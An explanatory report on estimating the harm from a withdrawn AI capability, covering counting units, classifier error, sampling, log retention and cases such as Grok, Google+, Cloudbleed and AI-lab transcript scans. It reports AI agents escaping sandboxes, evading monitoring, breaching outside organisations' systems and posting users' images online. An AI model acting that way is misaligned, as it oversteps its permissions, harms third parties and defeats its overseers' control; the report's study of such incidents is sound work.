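# Estimating how much harm a withdrawn AI capability caused before it was switched off

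## What is being estimated

In January 2026 the social network X restricted the image-editing feature of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after users had turned ordinary photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised pictures. Outside researchers then estimated from samples that Grok had produced millions of sexualised pictures.

When an AI developer switches off a capability because people came to harm through it, the question is how often that happened while the capability was on. A food company faces a similar question after a recall, when it has to establish how many bad tins left the factory, how many people opened one and how many fell ill. The AI developer usually has an advantage over the food company because its service keeps a record of what it produced, at least for a while. But the question has several correct answers, which can differ by a factor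 of a thousand.

A *withdrawn capability* is a feature, a model or a model behaviour that a developer has switched off, restricted or rolled back to an earlier version. The *exposure window* runs from when the capability becomes available until the developer has effectively switched it off, which may be days after the announcement if an older app or a second website still gives access. A *harmful use* is one instance in which the capability did what the developer withdrew it for, whether or not a user asked for it. *Prevalence* is the share of all requests, outputs or users in the exposure window that involve a harmful use. Multiplying the prevalence among requests by the total number of requests gives a count of harmful uses.

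### From request to injury

A count of harmful uses is still not a count of injured people. Someone makes a request, and the model fulfils it or refuses. Somebody then saves, sends or posts the output, or nobody does. At the end of this chain a person may or may not come to harm. When a model acts unasked, the chain starts with a task instead of a harmful request, and the model's attempt either succeeds or fails; the rest is the same. With one output per request, the chain is a multiplication:

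people injured = requests made × share fulfilled × share of outputs used or spread × people injured per output used or spread

If a model fulfils half of 10,000 requests, users spread 6% of the outputs, and each output they spread injures two people, then 600 people are injured. But if the fulfilment rate, the share spread and the injuries per output could each be half or double the assumed value, the total could be anywhere from 75 to 4,800, even though the number of requests is exact.

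Each factor needs its own data. The number of requests comes from the prompts the service has stored, including those the model refused. To measure the share fulfilled, someone also has to look at the outputs, because a model may answer a harmful request with a harmless picture without saying that it is refusing. People mostly used the outputs outside the service, so evidence of what they did with them comes from public posts, hosting sites and complaints. Grok is a partial exception, since it posted many of its pictures on X itself. Evidence of injury has to come from people, through interviews, surveys, medical files or court cases. Some people will never learn that a picture of them exists, while others may suffer badly from one that a single colleague saw.

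Most published figures count only fulfilled requests. The Grok estimates, for example, count pictures produced. A September 2026 figure from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, instead counts outputs that were spread. *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company reviewed the conduct of its agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. It found 53 instances in which agents had taken images that users had put into ChatGPT and posted them to image-hosting sites, under links that were not publicly listed. The number of people harmed is unknown and could be zero, because OpenAI declined to say whether the images identified real people or were AI-generated, according to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post.

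### Choosing a unit

Even at a single point in the chain, the total depends on what one counts, such as accounts, requests or pictures. An invented service, for example, returns four pictures for every request it fulfils. After the developer withdraws the image feature, staff find in the logs three accounts that asked for sexualised pictures of real people.

| Account | What the user did | Requests | Fulfilled | Pictures | People shown |
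|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Uploaded a photo of a colleague and kept asking, over two conversations | 12 | 8 | 32 | 1 |
| B | Uploaded a photo of an adult football team and asked once | 1 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| C | Uploaded another photo of A's colleague and asked in one conversation | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| All | | 16 | 10 | 40 | 12 |

There are 12 victims rather than 13 because A and C used photographs of the same colleague. A press release could truthfully give the total as 16 requests, 40 pictures, 4 conversations, 3 users or 12 victims, and a newspaper could fairly call all of it one incident.

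The choice of what to count also affects which accounts a safety team prioritizes and how prevalent the harm appears. Account A produced 80% of the pictures but affected one of the twelve people, while account B affected the other eleven with a single request. A team will prioritize A if it ranks accounts by requests and B if it ranks them by victims. If 1,000 accounts sent 20,000 requests in the exposure window, harmful uses make up 0.05% of requests, but 0.3% of accounts had at least one.

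Requests are the easiest unit to count and sample, since the service logs each one separately. Outputs are a better unit for taking material down. Conversations make more sense where harm builds up over many messages and no single message looks bad, as when a chatbot gradually encourages a delusion. Counting accounts shows whether a few people caused most of the harm, although one person may hold several accounts. Most readers care about victims, but they are the hardest to count. In the example, the logs had no field showing that two photographs from two strangers were of the same colleague, so someone had to notice it.

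"Incident" is the loosest of these units. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach appears at least three times in the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) covers only that breach. A week later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) grouped it with breaches of four other platforms, and in August OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) added models from Meta and Anthropic. Counting entries would therefore count the Hugging Face breach at least three times and treat several separate breaches as one. A single affected organisation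 can also represent a lot of activity. Hale's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* (2026) reports that the agents allegedly scanned one United Nations data hub that many times in three months.

### Dozens, or tens of thousands

Two figures from late September 2026 show how much such choices can change the totals. On 25 September, OpenAI said it had notified "dozens" of third parties whose websites or services its agents might have affected. The next day, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for the news site Axios that OpenAI, its rival Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, was probably wrong, though understandably so, to treat the larger figure as the true size of what OpenAI had called dozens.

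OpenAI counted only the organisations that its own agents had affected, while the Axios sources counted episodes at more than one company. Many such episodes need not involve an outside organisation. The kinds Mills lists include getting past guardrails, escaping a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and trying to evade monitoring software.

The definitions also differed. The Axios sources counted as an incident any step that outside evaluators would consider problematic, whether or not the attempt succeeded, and most incidents had caused no known real-world harm. OpenAI notified organisations once it had verified a case against what it called "our disclosure criteria". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company began with cases in which its models might have bypassed a third party's security controls, made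 an online service less available or otherwise damaged a site. But OpenAI also alerts organisations when it cannot establish whether the information its agents reached was meant to be public, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), so a notice does not prove a breach.

Some of the Axios incidents come from test runs akin to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The companies perform hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small rate of misconduct can produce many incidents. A 5% rate over 400,000 runs, for example, would produce 20,000. Mills cites a measured rate from Anthropic, which found that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape the sandbox in 1.5% of runs of one test. Anthropic had designed that test so that the model could not finish the task without escaping, which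 makes the rate weak evidence about ordinary use.

Axios included tests, and OpenAI's count includes some too, because its notices also concern what agents did during training and testing, as Zahn points out in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. OpenAI counts a test run only if it reached somebody else's website, since a run that stayed inside the sandbox leaves nobody to notify, however badly the model behaved.

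Both figures can therefore be right. We can't calculate how much of the gap comes from each difference, because the Axios number comes from unnamed sources and has no published breakdown. Marcus asks a fair question about the Axios number: if most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm, what about the others? If 95% of 20,000 incidents were harmless, 1,000 would remain, far more than dozens.

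Other counts appeared the same month. On 16 September OpenAI released six reports of concerning behaviour with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. A person briefed on the review said it had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September, while The Jerusalem Post reported that more than 15 were already public. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, the day of the Axios story, but the new figure became public only around the start of October.

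All of these counts also came from an unfinished search. OpenAI was going through roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). It was working backwards month by month from the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still ranks as the most severe case. Unlike a feature, a behaviour that nobody intended has no launch date, so the start of the exposure window also has to be estimated.

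### How exact the answer has to be

People cannot read 50 petabytes of records, so OpenAI has AI systems filter them for possible cases, which human investigators then examine. A program that labels records in this way is a *classifier*. It will miss some harmful records and flag some harmless ones. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful records that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless records that it leaves unflagged.

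A classifier with high sensitivity and specificity can still produce a misleading count when harmful uses are rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 records are harmful, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 90 of the harmful records and 999 (1%) of the 99,900 harmless ones. That makes 1,089 flags, about eleven times the true number of harmful records, and only about one flag in twelve is correct. A developer can set the classifier to flag more readily, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, or less readily, which does the opposite.

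Instead of searching every request, reviewers can check a random sample by hand. If they draw 1,000 requests and find five harmful uses, the best guess at prevalence is 0.5%, but another sample might have contained two or nine. A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range. The method for calculating a 95% interval produces a range that contains the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Here the interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%, or 2,000 to 12,000 harmful uses in a million requests. It accounts only for chance differences between samples. If the service had already deleted the worst conversations, or the reviewers used a poor definition of harm, the true figure may be well outside the interval.

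Whether a sixfold range is good enough depends on what the estimate is for.

A rate is no use for warning victims, because it doesn't identify them. The search for people to warn should be sensitive, since a needless warning causes some worry but a missed one leaves a person or an organisation exposed. Speed also matters, so a developer should not wait for a reliable total before it warns anybody. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health data portal in June 2026. According to the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, the company discovered this in August and reported it on 10 September in an email to a general government inbox, which he called unacceptable, The Jerusalem Post reports.

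Removing material likewise requires a list of its locations. OpenAI could ask hosting companies to delete the 53 sets of posted images because it knew where they were, and most are now gone. An estimate that there were between 40 and 70 sets would not have helped anyone find them.

Estimates for reporting duties can be less precise but are needed sooner. If a law bases the duty on the number of people affected or the severity of the harm, the developer has to find out quickly whether the threshold has been crossed. A wide interval is enough if all of it lies above the threshold.

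Compensation is the most demanding use. A company can set money aside using a range for the total, but to pay a particular person it needs evidence that the harmful use happened, concerned that person and harmed them. Specificity matters much more here than in a warning, because a company that paid out on every flag in the example above would compensate 999 false claims along with 90 valid ones.

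To decide whether to restore the capability, and with what safeguards, the developer needs to know the prevalence of harmful use, measured in the same unit before and after the repair, and roughly how bad each harmful use is, but does not need names. An estimate that the old rate was between 0.2% and 1.2% is precise enough to show that a repaired version with a true rate of 2% is worse, but not whether a version at 0.4% is any better. To find that out, the developer would have to draw a larger sample from the old logs, if they still exist.

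## What an AI service records, and how to fill the gaps

Some of the old logs usually still exist, but seldom the most useful ones. An AI service writes several kinds of record about each request and deletes each kind after its own *retention period*. The records that reveal the most about what happened are also the most private and the largest, so the service usually deletes them first. After a year or two, an investigator may have little more than totals.

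### From the first counter to the last trace

An AI service adds each request it receives to running totals, such as requests per hour and the amount of text to bill each customer for. These traffic and billing counters show only how many requests there were, but that number is needed to turn a prevalence into a count. Services tend to keep them longer than any other record because accountants need them, they take up almost no space and they contain nobody's conversation. OpenAI, for example, classes usage statistics and billing information as "system data", separate from the prompts and responses that it calls customer content. The counters are limited by the categories somebody chose in advance. If a service counted all image requests together, nobody can work out from the total how many were edits of uploaded photographs.

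The service also records metadata for each request, with the time, account, network address, function called and size of the reply. This shows who used the capability and when. An investigator might learn from it that three accounts sent half of the suspicious traffic, or that use jumped on the day of a news story. Metadata is small enough to keep for longer than conversations, but it can identify a person, so a service has more reason to delete it than to delete a total.

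The same line may include the model version that answered and the settings in force, such as whether the image tool was on and which safety filter was running. An investigator needs these to decide which requests belong to the exposure window. The developer's release history normally survives for years and gives the date of each version. But if the developer first tried a feature on 5% of users, only the lines for individual requests show which users had it, and those lines are deleted with the rest of the metadata.

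Prompts and outputs are the only records that let a reviewer see directly whether a use was harmful. By default, OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days in the abuse-monitoring logs for its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. Anthropic deletes them from its API within 30 days, with some exceptions, according to its page *How long do you store my organization's data?* The period can also depend on the function. OpenAI keeps no content from audio transcription, but it keeps stored conversations until the customer deletes them.

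A month-long retention period can end before an investigation begins. OpenAI shut down its Videos API on 24 September 2026. Its documented policy gave customers 48 hours to download a generated video, after which OpenAI kept it for 30 days to monitor abuse. On that schedule, OpenAI deleted the last videos around 26 October, so someone who began counting in November would have found only those it had a special reason to keep.

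Consumer chat apps keep conversations for longer because users want to return to them. Anthropic stores a chat until the user deletes it, then removes it from its systems within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* Someone who has made an illegal picture has more reason to delete the chat than someone who asked for a recipe, so a sample of the surviving chats would probably understate how common such pictures were.

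If Anthropic's safety systems flag a chat, the company keeps the chat for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven, so a score may remain for as long as five years after the chat is deleted. An investigator can count these scores but can't check them against the conversations, and classifiers make mistakes. Classifiers are also designed to detect the harms their developers had in mind at the time. If a developer withdrew a capability because of a harm nobody had foreseen, low scores from before the withdrawal are little evidence that the capability was harmless.

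User reports arrive days or months after the event. Anthropic keeps feedback and the conversation data submitted with it for five years. Reports are often the first sign of what kind of harm is happening, but they are a poor measure of how often it happens because nobody knows what share of harmful uses people report. A user who asked for a sexualised picture of a colleague will not complain about getting it, and the colleague may have no account to report it from.

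The last layer of records lies outside the service, in public posts, copies on hosting sites, search-engine caches and the server logs of websites that an agent visited. These records show where outputs went. The developer's retention schedule does not apply to them, so they may still exist after its own logs have been deleted. However, private messages and pictures saved to a phone leave few such records.

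An investigator who wants the short-lived records has to stop routine deletion first. If a service keeps content for 30 days, staff who suspend deletion on the day they withdraw a feature will have records of its last 30 days of use, but if they wait two weeks, they will have only the last 16. OpenAI's terms allow longer retention where it is reasonably necessary to protect a third party from harm.

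### Records the developer never had

Some business customers have *zero data retention*, a contract term under which the provider does not store their prompts or the model's responses after processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a planned system that would look for misuse across several requests from such a customer and send OpenAI only the category and severity of each alert. OpenAI could count the alerts, but it could check them only if the customer chose to share the content. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images for review if they are flagged as possible child sexual abuse material.

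Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, even for most customers who otherwise have zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the data is kept because some attacks are visible only across many requests, as when someone tries hundreds of rewordings of a forbidden request to find one the model will answer. If a customer reaches the model through Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's cloud, however, the retained data stays there, and Anthropic may need that company's help to search it.

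When a model runs on a customer's own computers, the developer's only records may be a contract and some invoices. With an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, the developer doesn't even have a list of customers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company reverted an update of its hosted model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Existing copies of such a model keep working, so the exposure window has no end.

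Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because one copy may serve a million requests or none, and an automated system may fetch the same model every night. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests getting data from the companies that host models, which can count downloads and, when they run a model for others, queries and users. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes inferring patterns of misuse from what people do with comparable hosted models. This may show the kinds of misuse, but it probably underestimates the rate, because someone who plans to misuse a model has a reason to pick a copy that nobody is watching.

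### Keeping one request in a hundred

A service that cannot keep every request, whether for cost or for privacy, can keep a random sample as the requests come in. If it keeps each request with a known probability *p*, each kept event stands for 1/*p* events. Adding these weights together gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

estimated total = sum of 1/*p* over all kept events

If a service keeps each event with the same probability *p*, dividing the number of harmful uses in the sample by *p* estimates the total. At *p* = 1%, each kept event counts as 100. This works because the sample contains, on average, *N* × *p* of *N* harmful uses. The estimate from any one sample will be somewhat higher or lower than the true total. If the sample contains *k* harmful uses, the standard error (the typical size of that chance difference) is about √(*k* × (1 − *p*)) / *p*. A 95% confidence interval extends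 roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate.

Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic for millions of sites, tested this method on a page whose hit count it knew. In February 2017 its staff loaded the page repeatedly. The page's own server counted 31,874 hits, and Cloudflare's debugging log, which kept 1% of requests, contained 316 of them, according to *Quantifying the Impact of "Cloudbleed"* (2017). Multiplying by 100 gives 31,600, which is less than 1% too low. The standard error is √(316 × 0.99) / 0.01, or about 1,770, which gives a 95% interval of 28,100 to 35,100, so Cloudflare was a little lucky to get so close.

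The relative error depends mostly on how many harmful uses end up in the sample, and very little on how busy the service is. If the sample contains 316 harmful uses, the error is about 11% in either direction. If a 1% sample contains ten, the estimate is 1,000, with an interval from about 480 to 1,840. If it contains none, there could still have been around 300 harmful uses, since a 1% sample would miss all 300 about one time in twenty.

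To estimate rare harms, a service should therefore save some kinds of requests with a higher probability than others. It might save every request that its classifier flags and a random 1% of the rest. Suppose reviewers then find 400 harmful uses among the flagged requests and six among the others. The estimated total is 400 + 6 × 100 = 1,000, with an interval from about 620 to 1,700. An analyst who mistook all the saved requests for a 1% sample would multiply 406 by 100 and get 40,600.

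To avoid that mistake, the service must store each record's sampling probability with the record. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, defines how to do this. It does not count zero as a sampling probability, because 1/*p* is undefined when *p* is zero. If a service excludes its zero-data-retention customers from the log, weighting the other customers' requests cannot recover the missing ones.

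Sampling single requests also breaks up conversations and distorts estimates of the number of accounts. If 1% of requests are sampled, an account with one harmful use has a 1% chance of appearing in the sample, but an account with 100 has a 63% chance. Multiplying the number of sampled accounts by 100 would greatly overcount heavy users. It is better to choose 1% of accounts at random and keep everything they send. Each sampled account then represents 100 accounts, and reviewers can read whole conversations. However, the estimate of total requests is less stable, because it depends on whether a few very active accounts happen to be in the sample.

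### Google+ and the missing three years

In March 2018, Google found a bug in its social network Google+. Users could let an outside app read their own profile and the public parts of their friends' profiles. Because of the bug, the app could also read details that friends had shared with that user but not made public, such as email address, occupation and age. Google patched the bug immediately, according to *Project Strobe*, its October 2018 announcement.

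Google kept logs of this interface for only two weeks, which it described as a privacy measure, so it analysed the two weeks before the patch. It concluded that the bug might have affected up to 500,000 accounts and that up to 438 applications might have used the interface. It could not confirm which users the bug had affected, and it found no evidence that any developer knew of the bug or had misused the data.

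*Google+ Will Shut Down After Security Hole Exposed User Data* (Corbett, 2018), published in Fortune, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation that found outside developers had access from 2015 until March 2018. The two weeks of logs therefore covered a little over 1% of those roughly three years. The Journal put the number of users at 496,951, presumably the unrounded form of Google's figure.

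Google did not disclose the bug for about six months, until 8 October 2018, the day The Wall Street Journal published *Google Exposed User Data, Feared Repercussions of Disclosing to Public* (2018). Shareholders of Google's parent company, Alphabet, sued, and Ikuta (2021) set out their allegations in a US appeals court opinion, *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*. In April 2018 Google's legal and policy staff had written a memo warning that disclosure would probably bring "immediate regulatory interest". Facebook was then being criticised because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested its users' data, and the memo warned that Google might receive similar attention or even replace Facebook as the focus. According to the complaint, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, approved a plan to conceal the bug. Alphabet then filed two quarterly reports that declared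 no material change in its risks.

The court held that the shareholders had adequately alleged those reports were misleading, and let that part of the case continue. Alphabet settled for $350 million, and a judge approved the settlement in September 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet $350 Million Investor Accord, Legal Fees Approved* (2024).

Google said it did not notify users because the case met none of its criteria, one of which was whether it could accurately identify the people to inform. Its short logs were therefore one reason it did not tell users. This is a weak reason, since Google could have notified every Google+ user without knowing which of them the bug had affected. It could also have checked whether the developers of the 438 applications had records that it no longer held. SC Media's *Google+ API glitch exposed user profile data to developers* quotes the privacy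 advocate Paul Bischoff, who pointed out that Google had not reported contacting or auditing those developers.

The EFF, a digital rights group, concluded at the time that there was no way to know how many people the bug affected over three years. The same person can be counted in more than one fortnight, so the total depends on how many accounts recur. Three years contain about 78 fortnights. If the apps reached the same 500,000 accounts in each one, the three-year total is 500,000. If they reached entirely new accounts each time, it is 78 × 500,000, or 39 million. If 400,000 accounts recurred every fortnight and 100,000 were new each time, it is 8.2 million. For requests, multiplying one fortnight's count by 78 might be a reasonable first guess, because each request happens only once.

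All three totals fit the surviving log equally well, because nobody can tell from one fortnight's data how much the accounts changed from one fortnight to the next. Google could have checked how many accounts in the second week were missing from the first, but one week's turnover is a poor guide to turnover over three years. The totals also assume that every fortnight was as busy as the one in the log. If earlier fortnights were busier, the true total could be higher than 39 million. The shareholders' complaint put Google+ at 395 million monthly active users.

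The users affected by a second Google+ bug, in November 2018, were easier to count. The bug lasted six days, less than half of the two weeks for which Google had kept logs of the earlier interface. Thacker (2018), in *Expediting changes to Google+*, confirmed that it affected about 52.5 million users and said that Google had begun to notify them. This figure is a hundred times larger than the one for the first bug and much more reliable.

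### How Cloudflare counted its leaks

Cloudflare had a similar gap in its records in February 2017, but it had more information to fill it. When a web page ended in broken code and its site used certain Cloudflare features, a bug that became known as Cloudbleed made Cloudflare's software read past the end of the page into neighbouring memory. The software then sent whatever it found there, including fragments of other customers' traffic, to whoever had requested the page. A Google security researcher reported the problem on 18 February, and Cloudflare stopped most of the leakage within 47 minutes of receiving the details.

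The release history showed when the exposure window began. Cloudflare's incident report of 23 February (Cloudflare, 2017) explained that the faulty code was years old but had leaked nothing until the company began to introduce a second program beside it. The first feature to use the new program went live on 22 September 2016, so no leak could have occurred before then. A second feature followed on 30 January 2017 and a third, the main cause of the leaks, on 13 February.

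After the event, Cloudflare also added a check that stopped the software at the end of the page and logged each time the old version would have read on. With the features back on from 21 February, it could see how often live traffic would have triggered the bug, and it hoped to estimate the earlier leaks from that. An AI developer can do something similar by counting attempts to use a capability after blocking it. But that count may not reflect earlier use because, unlike broken web pages, users react to news of a scandal. Some stop asking because they know the feature is gone, while others come to test the block.

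The incident report gave only a peak rate, about one in every 3.3 million requests between 13 and 18 February. The follow-up study, six days later, gave totals for two periods:

| Period | Sites that could trigger the bug | Estimated leaks | Leaks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September to 13 February | fewer than 180 | 605,037 | about 4,200 |
| 13 to 18 February | 6,457 | 637,034 | about 127,000 |
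| Whole window | | 1,242,071 | |

The daily rate was thirty times higher in the last five days than before. If Cloudflare had known only about those five days and applied their rate to the whole window, it would have estimated 19 million leaks, about fifteen times its actual estimate. Splitting the window at the release of the third feature avoids this error. The totals are still estimates, and their last few digits are not meaningful.

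Cloudflare says its totals come from its logs and doesn't set out the full calculation, but it does describe the records it had. The 1% sample went back only to 8 February, because Cloudflare had deleted the older entries. Crash logs and hourly counters for each site covered the earlier months. The counters recorded the number of requests, bytes sent and distinct network addresses. The bug sometimes made the software crash, and Cloudflare ran pages known to trigger it on a test system to find out what share of the time this happened. Dividing the number of crashes by that share gives an estimate of the leaks that doesn't depend on the traffic logs. Cloudflare reported that the crashes were in line with its estimate, which is the best reason to trust it.

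The company searched the same records for anyone who had found the bug and was using it to collect data. In the sample, it looked for addresses that had loaded a page on a vulnerable site more than 1,000 times and received unusually large replies. It found seven, all with innocent explanations. This is good evidence against large-scale collection in those ten days but weak evidence against collection on a small scale, because someone who loaded a leaking page 20 times had an 82% chance of not appearing in a 1% sample of requests. For the months before, Cloudflare had only the crash logs and the hourly averages, which it admitted were much noisier. It found no sign of an attack in either.

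The logs did not record what had leaked, but search engines had stored copies of the affected pages. Cloudflare had them delete more than 80,000 copies and analysed a sample of several thousand. The average leak contained 0.44 cookies, small files that can let a thief into someone's account. The sample contained no passwords, but Cloudflare rightly warned that some could still have leaked. If the sample had 3,000 pages, finding none would still be compatible with one leak in 1,000 containing a password, or about 1,200 leaks in all.

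Cloudflare was less careful when it told customers about their own risk. It calculated the expected number of leaks from a customer's traffic, which was below one for the more than 99% of customers with fewer than 10 million requests a month. It therefore told them to expect that none of their data had leaked. But by the same calculation, a customer with a million requests a month has an expected 0.11 leaks, or roughly a 10% chance of at least one. The expected total across many thousands of such customers is large.

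### Estimating what nobody recorded

For a period with no saved prompts or outputs, the count is still the number of requests multiplied by the prevalence. The counters often still show the number of requests, but the prevalence is an assumption that somebody has to justify.

If the counters have gaps too, the developer has to model how use grew. Suppose a feature received 1 million requests in its first month and 8 million in its fourth, and the counts for the two months between are missing. The missing total is 6 million if requests doubled every month, and 9 million if they rose by the same number each month. Invoices, app-store downloads or published user numbers may help to decide between these totals. If they don't, the estimate should include both.

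Prevalence is harder to estimate because it changes with the model, the filters and the users. The surviving logs usually cover the last weeks before the withdrawal, which are often the worst because a trend spreads, newspapers write about it and more people try it before the developer switches the feature off. Applying the rate from those weeks to the whole period since launch would then overstate the total. It could understate the total if the developer had tightened its filters shortly before the withdrawal. If the developer still has the earlier model version, it can run the same test prompts on that version and the final one to see how much more readily the earlier one complied. This corrects for changes in the model but not for changes in how many people were asking.

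As with Cloudbleed, the remedy is to divide the exposure window wherever something changed, and to apply a measured rate only to periods that resemble the one it came from. In this invented example, a photo-editing feature ran for 120 days and the service kept content for 30.

| Days | Who could use it | Requests | Content kept | Prevalence | Harmful uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | Paying users | 2 million | No | Unknown | Unknown |
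| 61–90 | Everyone | 6 million | No | 0.1% (assumed) | 6,000 |
| 91–105 | Everyone | 5 million | Yes | 0.1% (measured) | 5,000 |
| 106–120 | Everyone, after a post about misuse went viral | 7 million | Yes | 1% (measured) | 70,000 |

The recorded month contains 75,000 harmful uses in 12 million requests, or 0.625%. Most of those harmful uses came after the viral post, so applying that rate to the 8 million earlier requests, which would add 50,000 harmful uses, probably overstates the harm. For days 61 to 90, when the feature was open to the same public but the post had not yet appeared, 0.1% is the better guess, and it adds 6,000.

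For the first 60 days, there is no measured rate from a similar group. Paying users might misuse the feature less because the service has their card details, or more because they are keener on it. If no evidence supports the scaling, the developer can only give worst-case bounds, which assume that either none or all of the 2 million requests were harmful. The total then lies between 81,000 and about 2.1 million.

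Other surviving records can often narrow such a range. Suppose the metadata shows that only 150,000 of the 2 million requests included an uploaded photograph, which was required to make a sexualised picture of a real person. Suppose also that reviewers had confirmed 300 harmful uses from complaints at the time. The photograph count lowers the maximum total to 231,000, and the confirmed cases raise the minimum to 81,300. The developer may add that a rate of 0.1% in the first 60 days would give a total of 83,000, as long as it labels this as a guess.

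Counts of distinct users need different bounds, because the same account can be active in more than one period. The lower bound is the number of different accounts with a confirmed harmful use in the surviving records. The upper bound adds every other account that could have used the feature while there were no records.

None of these ranges is a confidence interval, because nobody can put a percentage on how likely it is that users behaved the same way in a month without records. Even the range from 81,300 to 231,000 assumes that the figure of 6,000 for days 61 to 90 is correct. If a post similar to the viral one appeared on a smaller forum a month earlier, the true total could be above 231,000.

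## Searching stored transcripts for harmful uses

If a developer still has the prompts and outputs, it can search them for harmful uses instead of inferring those uses from counters. A *lookback scan* is a search of stored records for harmful uses that nobody caught at the time. Staff usually search transcripts. A transcript is the full record of one conversation or task. An agent's transcript includes every command it ran and every reply it got, so it may cover many hours of work.

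Such a scan narrows the records in stages, as OpenAI's search of its 50 petabytes did. Staff choose which records to search, and a cheap automatic filter goes through all of them. A language model reads what the filter flags, and people check what the model flags. Each stage costs more per transcript than the one before but handles far fewer transcripts. Each stage also misses some harmful uses, which later stages cannot recover.

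### From ten million transcripts to 700 cases

In this invented example, a service has 10 million stored transcripts, 1,000 of which contain a harmful use. The filter costs one cent per 1,000 transcripts, and the language model costs two cents per transcript. A person spends ten minutes on each transcript, which costs $5.

| Stage | Transcripts in | Transcripts passed on | Harmful ones among those passed on | Cost |
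|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the records | 10 million | 8 million | 900 | Some staff time |
| Filter | 8 million | 160,000 | 810 | $80 |
| Language model | 160,000 | 2,000 | 729 | $3,200 |
| People | 2,000 | 700 | 700 | $10,000 |

Each stage loses at most a tenth of the harmful transcripts it receives, but the losses multiply, so the sensitivity of the whole scan is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.96, or 70%. The three paid stages cost about $13,000. Having the language model read all 8 million transcripts would cost $160,000, and having people read them would cost $40 million.

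Choosing which records to search takes little computing, but staff need to know where the company keeps its logs. Teams, products and outside partners may all store transcripts in different places, so staff may overlook some. Cases lost at this stage are the hardest to notice, because the team may test its scan only on the 8 million transcripts it chose. It would then measure a sensitivity of 78% (700 of 900 cases), which doesn't count the 100 cases in the transcripts it left out.

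The filter may be a list of words, a search for web addresses or a small classifier. It misses harmful uses in slang, or in a language that nobody thought to include. A team can set it to flag many transcripts, since a false flag costs only two cents at the next stage, but some false flags will get past the language model to human reviewers. If the team widens the filter to flag 10% of transcripts instead of 2%, its sensitivity might rise from 90% to 98%. Assuming the language model makes mistakes at the same rate as before, the scan would then find about 60 more cases and cost about $39,000 more, or roughly $600 per extra case. Two-thirds of the extra money would pay for people to read flagged transcripts, nearly all of them harmless.

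A language model can use context that a filter ignores, for instance to distinguish a burglary in a short story from a plan for a real one. But it may overlook one harmful step in a very long transcript, and it mostly finds the kinds of harm its instructions describe.

The people who make the final decision also make mistakes. A reviewer who has just rejected fifty false alarms may reject the next flag too quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar problem in the company's checks of training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns. Automated monitors had flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

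### Anthropic's two scans

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began its first scan, on 23 July 2026, to check whether its own models had done anything similar. It searched transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model must break into a fictional target's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 runs in which the model could have obtained internet access. By the next day they had found three incidents in which a model had reached the real internet and got into a real organisation's systems without permission. The three incidents comprised six runs, because four runs of the same test had attacked the same organisation and were counted as one incident.

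Until then, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. It does not give the sample's size, but a random 1% of the 141,006 transcripts would have had a 94% chance of missing all six runs. Sampling is better suited to measuring common behaviour than to finding such rare cases.

The first scan also missed an incident. Anthropic had many transcripts to search and wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. The search missed a set of relevant transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. When they scanned it, they found a fourth incident, from January 2026. The earliest of the first three dated from April, so the known start of the problem moved back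 by about three months.

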